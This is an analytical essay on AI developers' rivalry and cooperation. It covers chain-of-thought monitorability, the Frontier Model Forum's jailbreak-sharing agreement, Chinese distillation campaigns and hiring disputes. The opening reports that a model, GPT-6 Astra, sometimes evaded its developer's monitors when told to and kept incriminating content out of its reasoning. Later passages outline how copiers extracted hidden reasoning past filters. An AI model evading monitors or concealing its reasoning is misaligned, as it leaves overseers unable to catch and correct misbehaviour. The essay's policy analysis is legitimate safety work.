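OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol, and OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

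That week The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with 40 others, replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He said Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of that of the 2023 model GPT-4. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI also said it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often.

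It is unclear how much the architecture contributed to the drop in monitorability. Raschka argued that looping does not by itself suppress written reasoning, since it adds computation before the next word just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have much the same effect. OpenAI mainly blamed the model's greater abilities. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that OpenAI used only a little recurrent depth but doubts this explanation, because monitorability fell further than one would expect from the growth in ability. If Pachocki's account is right, OpenAI did hold back, since more looping might have made Astra cheaper or more capable, but outsiders cannot tell how much it gave up.

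Pachocki said he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". A developer that believes OpenAI has abandoned readable reasoning has the same motive to follow, whether or not the belief is true, and OpenAI could do little to reassure its rivals while it kept the architecture secret.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* offers a way to provide that assurance. Companies would regularly report, with outside verification, how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. The proposed measure is Google DeepMind's opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest series of computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. A developer could report it without revealing much else about its design. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 was a figure of this general kind, but nobody outside OpenAI had verified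 it.

Several OpenAI researchers wanted a joint commitment. Tomek Korbak, the paper's first author, who had by then moved to OpenAI, hoped that developers would agree never to train a leading model whose reasoning nobody could monitor. His colleague Jasmine Wang called for a standard across several laboratories. OpenAI itself wrote that it would not accept further deterioration "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model was safe, but it did not specify the limit, so rivals can't tell whether it has kept this promise.

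### Whether developers have followed the paper's advice

Developers have done the most work on testing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed inexpensive measures of whether a reader can follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning covers the steps needed to reach the answer. OpenAI introduced a larger set of tests, described in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* and *Monitoring Monitorability*. In one type, experimenters change a model's instructions, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.

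OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a mixed record of publishing information on chain-of-thought monitorability. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed the discussion of monitorability in their system cards. OpenAI later added results to the system cards of four older models and promised to report them for future models, as long as monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which audited the same three developers, found that none disclosed all four of the indicators it recommends. These cover how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitors catch, and how much the reasoning helps them catch it.

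Some of this disclosure is now required. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out that signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's evaluations by the time the model goes on sale.

The advice on training and release decisions has had the least visible effect. OpenAI released Astra despite the decline, though it monitored all of the model's tool use outside the company, which took significant computing power. This was compatible with the 2025 paper, which recommended only that developers weigh monitorability against other factors. A developer could release almost any model and still claim to have followed that advice, so one developer's compliance gives its rivals little reason to hold back.

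### Tools that rivals can use

OpenAI published the data and reference code for its monitorability tests so that other developers could report comparable results. A rival that uses them saves the work of designing its own tests, but it also makes its models easier to compare with OpenAI's, which may not be in its interest.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, offers a clearer example of a tool passing from one developer to another. In early 2025 Anthropic described a method of tracing which internal features of a model lead to a particular output. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, a model may first activate a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. That May, Anthropic released software that applies the method to models whose weights are public, including one of Google's. In August, researchers from Anthropic,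 Google DeepMind and three smaller organisations published a joint account of their work to reproduce and extend the method.

Google DeepMind got a working research method it didn't have to invent, and Anthropic got expert criticism and improvements from a competitor. Neither had to trust the other, because the software was useful to Google DeepMind whatever Anthropic did next. Anthropic gave away some of its lead in interpretability, but that is worth much less to a competitor than a lead in building models.

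### Common funds

If several developers pool money for safety research and the results are public, a developer that paid nothing can use them too. Each company would therefore prefer the others to pay.

Common funds have been small enough for companies to tolerate. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists to support independent researchers. That was about the same as the annual budget of the federal centre that tests AI models. The forum was still announcing new grantees in December 2025.

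The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, British and Canadian public bodies, and charitable funders. OpenAI joined in February 2026 with about £5.6 million, helping to bring the total to about £27 million. The money goes to academic and independent researchers who work on keeping AI systems under control and in line with human intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic are paying into the same fund, and neither controls who receives the money. Their payments contribute to a common good, but making them could not have let a rival gain much ground on either company.

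### Technical standards

In December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also helped found the Agentic AI Foundation, which belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of shared software projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside software such as databases and calendars. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for files that programmers write to instruct AI coding agents. The payments company Block contributed its own AI agent.

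OpenAI began supporting Anthropic's protocol in March 2025 for commercial reasons. A software company is more likely to build a connector if the same one works with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and each connector makes all three products more useful. A developer that stopped supporting the standard would lose access to those connectors.

In the terms of Askell and colleagues' model, cooperating with a cooperative rival (*a*) has a higher payoff here than defecting (*c*). Each company then does best by following the standard as long as it expects the others to do so, much as drivers keep to the same side of the road. Rivals can evidently maintain common rules without an authority above them when they gain nothing by breaking them. Readable reasoning is harder to protect because a developer might do better by abandoning it while its rivals keep theirs readable.

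### What developers publish and what they withhold

A sceptic could say that publishing safety research, like setting technical standards, is simply in a company's commercial interest and so is not evidence of restraint. It attracts researchers who care about safety, improves the company's reputation with customers and governments, and rarely reveals anything that would help a rival build a stronger model.

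Some publications help a developer's rivals or expose the developer to criticism. OpenAI's monitorability tests took expert work to build, and competitors can now use them for free. By publishing accounts of their training mistakes, Anthropic and OpenAI gave critics material to use against them and warned other developers to look for the same error. OpenAI also showed its account to Redwood Research before publication and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

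But the sceptic is right that the companies stop sharing safety information when it could help a competitor. Redwood's reviewer could not properly judge whether OpenAI's mistake had done harm without knowing how much reinforcement learning the company had done, and OpenAI left that out as commercially sensitive. The public first learned of Astra's recurrent depth from a news report, and Pachocki promised further details of the architecture later. In both cases OpenAI published its conclusion about safety but, for competitive reasons, withheld a fact that outsiders needed to check it. The reviewer found OpenAI's account reasonable for a reader who trusts the company, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects it of cherry-picking evidence, as its rivals have more reason than most to do.

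## The Frontier Model Forum and the joint defence against model copying

The Frontier Model Forum, which advised developers to prefer architectures with readable reasoning, also runs a private channel where members warn one another about attacks on their models. The Forum set up the channel to deal with dangers to the public, such as biological weapons. In 2026 three members began working through the Forum against Chinese companies that they accused of copying their models. Copying threatened the members' revenue as well as their safeguards.

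### Founding, members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, gave it three main tasks: identifying good safety practices, advancing safety research, and helping companies and governments share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's news list. The Forum had the same six members in May 2026, so it included neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer.

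The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for dealing with those risks. Its safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release, though the company need not ever have delayed one. Members commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

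The Forum's budget is small. In its first year, from July 2023 to June 2024, members paid $2 million in dues, according to its tax filing, which is reproduced on the website Siviq. The Forum spent just over $1 million, about a fifth of it on outside lawyers, and had only one employee besides its executive director, Chris Meserole. It made no grants from this money, so the AI Safety Fund does not appear in the accounts. Each voting member appoints one director to the board, so the companies both fund the Forum and choose who runs it. This makes it more a place for them to meet than a body with authority over them.

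### The March 2025 agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The announcement, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, defines three categories:

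- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers might be, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

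A private channel is useful for sharing jailbreaks. Suppose Anthropic discovers a prompt that gets Claude to explain how to grow a dangerous microbe, and suspects that it works on ChatGPT too. Publishing the prompt would let anyone use it, but saying nothing may leave ChatGPT vulnerable. A private warning lets OpenAI fix the fault before the prompt spreads, and Anthropic loses little by sending it, except any advantage it might have gained from OpenAI's embarrassment. The Forum had already tried something similar before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and the Forum notified researchers at the other companies.

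Information about dangerous abilities is more sensitive. A developer that warns its rivals that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks also reveals how far its research has progressed. The agreement therefore limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. They include detecting attacks, testing models, strengthening safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company may even use what it learns to create training data, provided the data address a known safety gap.

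Such limits are hard to enforce. An engineer who reads how a rival's model acquired a dangerous skill can't forget it when working on the next product. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with the exemption it gave OpenAI for safety testing.

Antitrust law gives the companies another reason to keep the agreement narrow, since sharing lists of jailbreaks carries much less legal risk than sharing release dates. The Forum has described its legal and technical arrangements only in general terms, saying they protect intellectual property, keep exchanges confidential and ensure compliance with antitrust law.

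Only members receive the shared information. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring what it might share with governments. It warned against requiring companies to report a problem to a regulator because they had told a competitor about it, arguing that companies would then share less. This is plausible, but under this arrangement the six largest contributors to the problem can know about a weakness while regulators and smaller developers do not.

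### What the members have shared

After nearly a year, the Forum reported in a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test questions on dual-use prompts, which could come either from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning an attack. One example is a question about how a virus spreads between cells. In May the Forum added that the shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements across its members.

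The Forum gave no figures and described no particular warning. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings the companies exchanged, whether one company supplied most of them, whether any company withheld its most embarrassing flaws, or what any company changed as a result. A jailbreak that still works should stay secret, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings and how many led to a fix without helping an attacker.

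The agreement was still in force in May 2026, ten months after Anthropic and OpenAI quarrelled over access to Claude. By then, the Forum was planning to extend it to frontier developers that were not members.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about companies that use a competitor's model as the teacher without permission.

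A small academic project shows how model copying works. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

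In this kind of training, the student receives a question and predicts the teacher's answer one word or part of a word at a time. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's output more probable. With enough examples, the student begins to answer new questions of the same type similarly to the teacher. The student's developer needs only the kind of text a paying customer can obtain, not the teacher's weights.

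Reinforcement learning requires many tasks and a reliable way to grade them, and a strong teacher model can also provide both. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader.

Copying saves the student's developer much of the cost of finding out what good answers look like. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, since a team can keep a useful answer and train on it many times. The most valuable text is often the teacher's reasoning, because it shows how to reach an answer. The Chinese journalist 许 reported an Anthropic experiment on this in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student trained only on summaries of the reasoning scored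 71.8%.

Both students had learned from Claude, so the comparison measures the extra value of full reasoning, not the value of distillation as a whole. But it explains why companies want to hide what their models write before answering.

According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

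### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to the US House of Representatives committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers and of using new methods to evade OpenAI's defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to The News, a Pakistani newspaper, OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through outside services that disguised where the requests came from. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect the models' outputs automatically.

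Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of a prompt and its reply.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believed it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
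| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, computer vision, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Programming and the use of tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. It sent about half as many queries as Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators used in their 2025 study of models' values. A large number of queries therefore doesn't prove copying, and Anthropic relied mainly on the pattern of the queries. An ordinary request to act as a data analyst, for instance, looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

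Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. The resellers run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers to make the copying harder to spot.

Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods, timing and the technical details attached to requests to identify the companies behind the accounts. It said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It found MiniMax's campaign still in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusation more credible, but outsiders can't examine the underlying records.

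Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Reuters, in a story carried by the broadcaster WDEZ, reported that Anthropic had disrupted campaigns from seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, about nine times the total in its February accusation. The Alibaba exchanges came from just over 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly 43,000 per account, and peaked at nearly 3 million a day.

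In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said that all the major American AI companies, including Google, Anthropic and xAI, had accused Chinese companies of distilling their models.

### Replies and defences

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. Moonshot and MiniMax do not seem to have answered Anthropic's February accusations publicly. When the US Commerce Department raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne.

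Distillation is legal, and it is common in other countries. Anthropic itself calls it a widely used and legitimate method. It objects to the false accounts, the evasion of its ban on Chinese customers and the breach of terms that forbid customers to train competing models without permission. Breaking those terms differs from stealing a company's secret files, although American officials warned in Chengdu that some of the activity could also amount to theft.

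Some American investors have less sympathy for the leading developers. Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, said he "would do nothing" about Chinese distillation, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). He suggested there was a case for an American distillation regime, which would let smaller American companies learn cheaply from the leaders too.

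Sources also disagree about how much copying has helped Chinese developers catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, describing distillation as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, blocking copying should leave Chinese developers well behind, whereas on the other view it would only slow them.

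Events in November gave each side some support. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had missed the planned date for its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective defences against distillation. But the same week, Z.AI released a model of 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) with a new design. Z.AI said it matched models three or four times as large, and if that is true, the progress came from engineering.

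### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share what they see

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Forum about attempts to copy their models. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* attributed the news to Bloomberg and described the effort as protecting the companies' commercial edge. Chinese models were cheaper to use, and businesses such as Pinterest and Airbnb had been trying them.

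The effort built on earlier contacts. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Other companies had helped it identify some of the copiers, because they had seen the same people on their own systems.

Pooling such signs helps because copiers spread their requests across several developers. Suppose a company buys 900 accounts and divides them equally between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each developer sees 300 accounts, perhaps too few to stand out among millions of customers. If Anthropic notices that some of its 300 share a payment card and tells the others, OpenAI and Google can search for the same card. The developers have to reveal something about their customers and security, which companies normally keep from competitors, but they don't need to reveal anything about how their models work.

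Fraudulent accounts fit the March 2025 agreement's definition of a threat because they give people access that a developer has not authorised. They fit its purpose less well, since the Forum had presented the agreement as a way to manage risks to national security and public safety. A copied model that only writes good software at a lower price endangers neither. The companies argue that copying also spreads dangerous abilities.

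Anthropic argued in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that distillation lets companies build models near the frontier, and that in practice they have released these models without equally strong safeguards. It gave Zhipu as an example of a company that had distilled American models' cybersecurity abilities. It is plausible that distilled models would have weaker safeguards, because a student model learns from the answers its developer chooses to collect, and a developer that wants a capable model has little reason to collect refusals.

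### The cost of turning copiers away

The same post described Anthropic's own defences and estimated that they had reduced the data copiers obtained by 90% to 99%. One defence stops newer customer accounts from editing the record of a conversation with Claude, which copiers had done to extract its hidden reasoning. Another is a pair of classifiers, automatic filters that look for extraction attempts. According to 许, the filters had caught people asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. They wrongly flag less than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic also bans accounts, sometimes within two hours of an attack, and since late September it has charged customers for requests that these filters block.

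Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, pointed out that a company trying to copy a model might buy conversations that other people have had with it. A filter on new requests would not prevent this.

The defences cost Anthropic money because copiers are paying customers. 许 reported that Anthropic had given up meaningful revenue by refusing requests amounting to trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Some legitimate customers also had to rewrite their software or pay for requests that Anthropic had blocked by mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry's incentives favoured doing nothing, and urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt defences because copiers would otherwise move to a less protected model.

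An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Three developers each lose 30 in future sales if any of them serves the copiers, who pay a total of 40, split equally among the developers that serve them. If all three refuse, nobody gains or loses. If only one serves the copiers, it gains 10 and the other two lose 30 each. If all three serve them, each loses about 17. Each developer does better by serving, whatever the others do, but all three are better off if everyone refuses than if everyone serves.

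That is a prisoner's dilemma, and sharing information does not by itself remove it. But the result depends on the amounts involved. If the copiers paid only 20, the only developer serving them would lose 10, so it would rather refuse as long as it expected the others to refuse too. Anthropic did not publish the revenue it gave up, so nobody outside the companies knows whether refusing the copiers is closer to costly restraint or to a sensible investment in future sales.

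### What the US government has done

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo about foreign distillation campaigns, singling out China. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he warned that copied products could appear to match American ones on some tests at a fraction of the cost, and that the copiers could deliberately remove security protections.

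Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, and that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model was misleading because it left out the true cost of the copied data.

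Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI and Anthropic released both in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the advisory is too imprecise to show how much copying contributed to any particular Chinese model.

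The agencies recommended that American companies detect suspicious use, subtly alter replies to suspected copiers, and share intelligence across developers, cloud platforms and resellers. Altered replies could harm honest customers mistaken for copiers. The three developers had already begun sharing intelligence in April, and the advisory gave this official support, but an advisory cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law.

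No formal penalties had followed by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Congress was considering two narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Pentagon, including on models substantially derived from Chinese ones. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, had suggested that the companies' own defences might reduce the need for the government to intervene.

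The strongest measure so far is a US licence requirement, in force since 19 November, for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access completely. The rule does not forbid distillation, but *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, presents copying as a way around the export controls on chips. Anthropic says that copying at scale itself requires advanced chips, so the controls limit copying too.

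China has objected. Martindale reported in September that it had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

### An alliance against outsiders

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and each had to tell the others something about its security. But sharing this information helped each of them almost immediately, and none had to slow down or give up a product. Their alliance is the kind of defensive confederacy Hobbes described.

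The March 2025 agreement is better evidence against him, although it attracted less attention. The members signed it a year before the joint action against Chinese copiers, and it covers dangers that would remain if every Chinese developer closed. For example, a criminal with a new jailbreak threatens the public whichever company's model he uses. The agreement also restricts what members may do with each other's information. Its weakness is that nobody outside the Forum can see whether they comply.

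The companies' motives are harder to separate. Their terms forbid all competitors, however careful, to train on their models, and Anthropic enforced its terms against OpenAI in 2025. This suggests a commercial motive, since a company concerned only with safety would not object to a copier whose safeguards were as good as its own. But a company concerned only with revenue might have kept the copiers as customers while they were profitable. Blocking copiers mostly serves both safety and commercial interest, so this case does not show which the companies would choose if the two conflicted.

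Successful defences could also change the race among the three American companies. Distillation lets latecomers learn cheaply from the leader, so blocking it increases the reward for being ahead. That might intensify the race, as in Askell and colleagues' model. But blocking distillation also gives the American companies a longer lead over their Chinese rivals, which makes it easier to delay for testing. Which effect is larger depends on whether each American company worries more about China or about the other two.

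The comparison with Hobbes fits relations between American and Chinese developers much more closely. American companies offered a service, Chinese companies allegedly used false identities to exploit it, and each new defence led to a new way round it. No court or regulator has authority over both sides. The Forum's plan to share warnings with developers outside its membership could test whether even these companies can cooperate, since a jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon would endanger people in both countries. But the American companies would have to send their warnings to the firms they accuse of breaking into their systems.

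## Hiring raids, trade-secret suits and espionage

The companies that joined forces against Chinese copiers also take from one another, mostly by hiring each other's staff. Few researchers have trained a leading model, and those who have remember much of the method. A developer that hires one can learn things about a rival that it could not learn by questioning the rival's model.

### Meta's hiring campaign

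Meta began the most expensive of these raids after its Llama 4 models disappointed in the spring of 2025. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 June Zuckerberg sent staff a memo naming 11 other recruits, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic.

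OpenAI and Meta disagreed about how much Meta was offering. Altman said on a podcast in June that Meta had promised some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, since only a few senior posts paid that much and the money was not a simple signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, publicly denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus. The New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million.

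OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He promised to adjust pay. In August, OpenAI gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, according to The Verge. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to individual Anthropic employees. He argued that it would be unfair to pay one employee ten times as much as an equally good colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick that person.

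Some recruits left Meta despite the pay it offered. Wired reported in August 2025 that at least three of the new unit's recruits had already resigned, two of them to return to OpenAI after less than a month. Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had hired from Apple with a package reportedly worth more than $200 million, left for OpenAI in early 2026. There seems to be no full public count of how many others stayed.

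OpenAI also raided a rival in January 2026, rehiring Barret Zoph and Luke Metz from Thinking Machines. They had left OpenAI to help found the start-up with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Another of its founders had gone to Meta three months earlier.

Chen's comparison of Meta's hiring to burglary is understandable but wrong. Hobbes wrote that people who fight for gain use violence to make themselves masters of others. Meta made job offers, which many people declined, and those who accepted could later leave.

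### Hiring the leaders and licensing the technology

A company can also hire a start-up's best people and license its technology without buying the start-up. Google did this in July 2025 with Windsurf, which made a programming tool. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license some of Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and a small group of researchers. Google took no shares, and Windsurf could still license the technology to others. Most of the staff stayed at Windsurf, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of the company within days.

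Licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff can be faster than buying the company. Large acquisitions in the United States normally require the buyer to notify the antitrust authorities and wait at least 30 days, which a licensing and hiring deal may avoid. The hiring company also doesn't take on the start-up's debts or the employees it doesn't want. The authorities have examined some of these deals because they can affect competition in much the same way as an acquisition.

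### Why California allows the raids

A non-compete clause in an employment contract bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. Courts in most of the United States will enforce a reasonable one, but California, where most of the leading American developers have their main offices, treats nearly all as void. Britain allows them more readily than California does, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay.

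In many places outside California, an employer can ask a court to intervene on the grounds that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the employee will inevitably use the employer's secrets. California's courts reject this argument. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, traces the rejection to a 2002 case involving the lock maker Schlage, in which the court reasoned that the argument would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes. A 2010 ruling in a case against Intel added that possessing a trade secret is not in itself misappropriation. The employer has to show that somebody improperly acquired, disclosed or used it.

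Suppose an engineer at one developer spends six months on a training method that fails. A rival in California may hire her the next day, and she will not waste six months of its time on the same idea. She may not bring her experiment files or disclose the details of a secret method, but she takes most of what she has learned with her. It is often unclear where her skill ends and her old employer's secrets begin.

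Antitrust law forbids developers from ending the raids by agreeing not to approach each other's staff, the kind of truce that Hobbes's argument would lead people to seek. In 2010 the US Justice Department took action against Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies that had made such agreements, because they hold down wages. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a claim by the workers.

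The same freedom to change employers also spreads knowledge about safety. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable systems, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, followed in January 2026. The next month, OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, who deals with catastrophic risks, from Anthropic. People like these know which safeguards failed and why, information that companies rarely publish.

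It is harder to say whether the movement of staff makes the race safer overall. If rivals learn of a company's technical advances within months, the company gains less by cutting safety work to get ahead. But leaks also keep the leaders close together, which makes the race more dangerous in Askell and colleagues' model. A careful company can't count on a lead to give it time for testing if its former staff are helping rivals catch up.

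### xAI sues an engineer, then OpenAI

Musk's xAI tested the limits of California's rules in August 2025, when it sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li. The company alleged that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Li has denied wrongdoing. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reported that in September a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from any role at OpenAI involving generative AI. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

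xAI then sued OpenAI itself. It alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, and that Li and one other had taken source code and other confidential material. Employees had allegedly dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and downloaded xAI files while they were negotiating their offers. xAI wanted the court to conclude that OpenAI had encouraged the theft.

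Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) quotes her ruling: "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, built them into its systems or made anyone's job depend on handing them over.

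Tishler pointed out that the earlier order against Li had weakened xAI's position against OpenAI. The order may well have protected xAI's secrets, but it also kept Li from starting work at OpenAI, so xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used anything he took.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI asked for six months to investigate and that Lin refused, saying it should have done so before suing. The revised complaint centred on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted secrets related to Grok 4 because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and knew that its next ChatGPT update "could not compete" on complex reasoning (Stempel, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

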